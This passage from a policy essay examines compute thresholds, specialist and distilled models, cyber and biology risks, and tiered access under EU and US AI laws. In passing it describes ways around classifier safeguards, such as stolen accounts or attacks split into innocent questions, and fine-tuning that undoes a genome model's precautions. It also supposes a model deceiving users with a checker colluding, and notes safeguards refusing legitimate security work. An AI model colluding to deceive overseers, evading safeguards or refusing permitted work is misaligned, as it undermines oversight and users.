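where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It would greatly overestimate the figure for a mixture-of-experts model such as Leanstral 1.5, which uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. The three systems below are dense and have made-up but realistic sizes.

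Training a geometry model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of synthetic geometry takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of the threshold. The model also does only one kind of task, so it is clearly not general-purpose.

Suppose a company makes a theorem prover by fine-tuning a general model on 20 billion tokens of Lean. The general model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fine-tuning takes about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.06% as much. The prover passes the test because it writes text and its total training compute is far above 10²³ FLOP. The company can still argue that the prover is too narrow to count.

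That argument is harder to judge than it looks, because the definition doesn't make clear whether "capable" includes abilities that are suppressed but easy to recover. Chung and colleagues found that fine-tuning on formal mathematics can suppress a general model's ability to use tools without erasing it. A regulator who tested the fine-tuned prover might call it narrow, though anyone with its weights could restore much of that ability with about 100 examples.

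The rules also depend on who does the fine-tuning. The European Commission treats an outside company as the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than about a third of the original training compute. For this prover, that would mean training on roughly 12 trillion more tokens. If the original developer does the fine-tuning, the Commission regards the result as a later stage of the same model.

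The general model that calls both the prover and the geometry model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is general-purpose but just below the threshold for systemic risk. Adding the compute of the other two models would bring the total to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

The guidelines don't explicitly cover this case, but the more natural reading is that the whole product is a system containing three models, each with its own compute count. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* separates models from AI systems, the products that contain them. According to the law firm CMS, a system built on a general-purpose model is a "general-purpose AI system" if it can serve a variety of purposes. Under the guidelines, developers should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which might seem to include the tools.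 Even if the tools are not counted, they could matter indirectly, because a developer who contests a systemic-risk classification is supposed to describe how it expects the model to use tools.

### Calling, distilling and merging specialists

The same specialists can also count differently depending on how a developer uses them. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model makes two copies and trains each on another trillion tokens, one on Lean and the other on geometry. This extra training takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP per copy.

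| How the general model gets the specialists' skills | Compute counted for the general model |
|---|---|
| It calls them as tools | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| It trains on their outputs | 9.2 × 10²⁴ |
| The developer merges their weights into it | 10.2 × 10²⁴ |

Only the merged model crosses the threshold. The Commission counts the compute behind weights that a developer merges, but not the compute used to train a teacher for distillation. For distillation, the developer counts the compute used to train the student and to generate any private training data, including data it discards. In the table, the student trains on 200 billion tokens, which the developer kept from an assumed 600 billion generated by the specialists. Generating a token takes about 2 × P operations, compared with 6 × P for training on one, because no learning takes place.

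In practice a regulator might not notice these differences, because the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. The first row is also debatable, because the Commission defines a model so broadly that it might treat the two specialists as stages of the general model's own development and count them as well. The third row counts the shared pretraining only once, which seems fair, but the guidelines don't state this explicitly.

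The exemption for teacher models has a practical reason, since a small company that distils a large model may not know how much compute went into it. But it also lets a model gain skills that took a lot of compute to develop without that compute being included in its count. The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The amended definition, which the governor signed in March, no longer includes this provision.

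### Whether dangerous abilities come with general improvement

Compute thresholds make the most sense if dangerous abilities tend to appear in models that are strong at everything. Cybersecurity is the best example so far. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

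The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, confirmed the skill. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

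These tests measured the model's skill but couldn't show where it came from. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of that, and "not explicitly trained" could mean many things. Much of hacking is reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked, which is also how programmers fix bugs. Public code repositories are also full of security flaws and their fixes. The transfer here may therefore be between two very similar tasks, and it is weak evidence about whether a model that gets better at geometry will also get better at hacking.

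Google's results are consistent with Anthropic's account, because Google's ordinary model found nearly as many problems in the Chrome browser as the security model made from it. If most of the skill comes with ordinary coding ability, a developer can't avoid it by leaving hacking out of the training, and every strong coding model needs a security test. A rule that applied only to models sold for cybersecurity would miss most of the risk.

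Compute is still a rough guide to which models need testing. As training methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold over time. The European Commission can change the EU's thresholds. In California, a state department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

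### Biology models below the thresholds

Biology presents the opposite problem, because a narrow model could be dangerous without being good at anything else. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's genome model, has about 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if each letter counts as a token. This is more than 20 times the EU's lower threshold, but the model writes DNA instead of language, so it probably isn't general-purpose. Its training compute is also far below the American thresholds, and its developers did not design it for general output.

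A model like this can design as well as predict. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses are harmless to people and may be useful as medicine. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data.

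That precaution may not last once the weights are public. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, but it scored only 0.6 at recognising variants of the Covid virus that escape the immune system, where guessing scores 0.5. This is evidence that fine-tuning can undo some of the precaution, but it falls far short of showing that the model could help someone design a dangerous virus.

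President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models. Evo 2 would have been well above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller foundation models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws, but it did not mention narrow models.

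A biology model is harder to misuse if its user doesn't know what to ask for or what to do with the answer. A general model could supply some of that knowledge, so the two together may be riskier than either alone. California and New York laws cover this case only partly, because their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude harm that a frontier model causes together with other software, unless the frontier model "materially" contributed to it. If the general model supplied the plan and the biology model supplied the sequence, a court would have to decide whether the plan was a material contribution.

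A rule based on training data, like the one in the 2023 order, would fit biology models better than one based on generality. Governments could also require companies that manufacture DNA to check every customer's order for dangerous sequences. These checks would work the same way whether a narrow model, a general model or a person designed the sequence.

### One set of weights with different access

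If a dangerous skill comes with a useful one, a developer can't easily sell a model with only the useful skill, but it can sell different levels of access. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for ordinary customers, has the stricter ones. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to selected users.

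Safeguards can sit largely outside the model's weights. A smaller model, called a classifier, reads each request and answer and blocks those that look dangerous. The customer's account determines which checks apply. A hospital's security team could then ask the model to test the hospital's network, while an anonymous user who sent the same request would get a refusal.

This is cheaper than training a separate model for each group, and the developer can tighten the rules within hours. But it depends on the developer judging users correctly. A criminal may steal an approved account or disguise an attack as a series of innocent programming questions. Safeguards can also block defenders who lack approval. In Google's browser test, they made some models refuse legitimate security work.

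Sharing weights also makes theft more serious. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would also have Mythos 5.1, because the safeguards that separate them would stay on Anthropic's computers. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. But stealing weights counts as a critical safety incident under the California and New York laws only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft that caused neither.

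Under European law, a developer can't keep a model out of the systemic-risk class by arguing that its safeguards remove the danger, because the European Commission regards the underlying model as still posing the risk. This is a sensible approach to systems that share weights. The same reasoning suggests that evaluators should test the least restricted version, since a test of Fable alone could mostly measure how well the classifier works.

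Developers can't control who uses a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Evo 2. A separate specialised model with private weights, like Google's Flash Cyber, is a compromise. Someone who stole the public version wouldn't get the specialised model's extra training, though Google's comparison suggests that this training adds little.

### The case for keeping systems narrow

Some people think developers should avoid building one system that can do everything, even if they could control who uses it. The engineer Eric Drexler gave an early and detailed version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of these services would design and test new ones. People could then have a system for almost any task without building a single agent that pursues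 its own long-term goals. A service with a clear job is also easier to test, and services from different developers can check one another's work.

Drexler's argument is about how people organise AI systems, and it doesn't strictly require separate weights. One general model could fill many bounded roles, as GPT-5.4 did in Rethlas, where it wrote and checked proofs in separate roles. But sharing weights weakens the checking. If the model has a blind spot, the prover and the checker both have it, and if the model tried to deceive its users, the checker might cooperate.

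Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a more direct proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A protein model has only high intelligence, while a self-driving car may have high autonomy and high intelligence. Aguirre would let developers build powerful tools like these, under rules that get stricter as a system gains more of the three properties. Developers of systems with all three would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. He would also cap the compute used to train a system at 10²⁷ FLOP and the compute used to run it at 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

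Autonomy seems a better target for regulation than generality alone. A general model that answers questions and then stops is less worrying than one that works unsupervised for a week, even if the two have identical weights. Most current legal definitions don't make autonomy a condition, so they treat both the same way.

#### Competition

The most common objection is that narrow systems would lose in the market. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) argues that a system that can act and choose what to compute or learn next will outperform one that only gives advice, so its owners have a strong incentive to let it act. The results in theorem proving support this to some extent, since general models in simple loops now do most of what trained provers did. A company or country that gave up general models would lose those results, and would be at a disadvantage unless its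 rivals did the same.

The objection is weaker in fields such as weather forecasting, where specialised systems are still better or far cheaper. A rule favouring narrow systems would have few drawbacks there, but also little effect, because developers already build them. The rule would matter most in programming and scientific research, where general models are strongest and companies would resist it hardest.

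#### Enforcement

A regulator would also have to check that a system described as narrow had no broader abilities. This would be much harder to establish for a prover made from a general model, whose other abilities may only be suppressed, than for a model trained from scratch on geometry, which had nothing else to learn. To enforce such a rule, the regulator would therefore need to examine the training data and starting weights as well as the finished model's test scores.

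Compute caps are easier to define, and Aguirre favours them partly because a few companies make the most advanced chips. He also suggests building controls into the chips. But governments would need to agree on the caps internationally, and any fixed cap would gradually protect less as training methods improved. California's law asks officials to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify, but today outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's estimate of its compute.

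#### Recombination

Even if every system on the market were narrow, someone could connect them. A planner that only handles scheduling, a model that only writes code and a model that only searches the web could do many things together that none of them can do alone. Drexler relies on this, since his collection of services is supposed to be general as a whole. This is more of a problem for Aguirre, because the connected system might have all three properties he wants to keep apart.

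A limit on running compute could in principle cover connected systems, because it applies however many models share the work, but it would have to be much lower than Aguirre's. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) to write a token. If 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, each wrote 100 tokens per second, they would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 0.2% of his cap. With a model ten times larger, they would still need only 2%. A cap low enough to stop such a group would also stop a company from serving a few tens of thousands of ordinary customers at once, unless the law distinguished between agents that work together and unrelated users.
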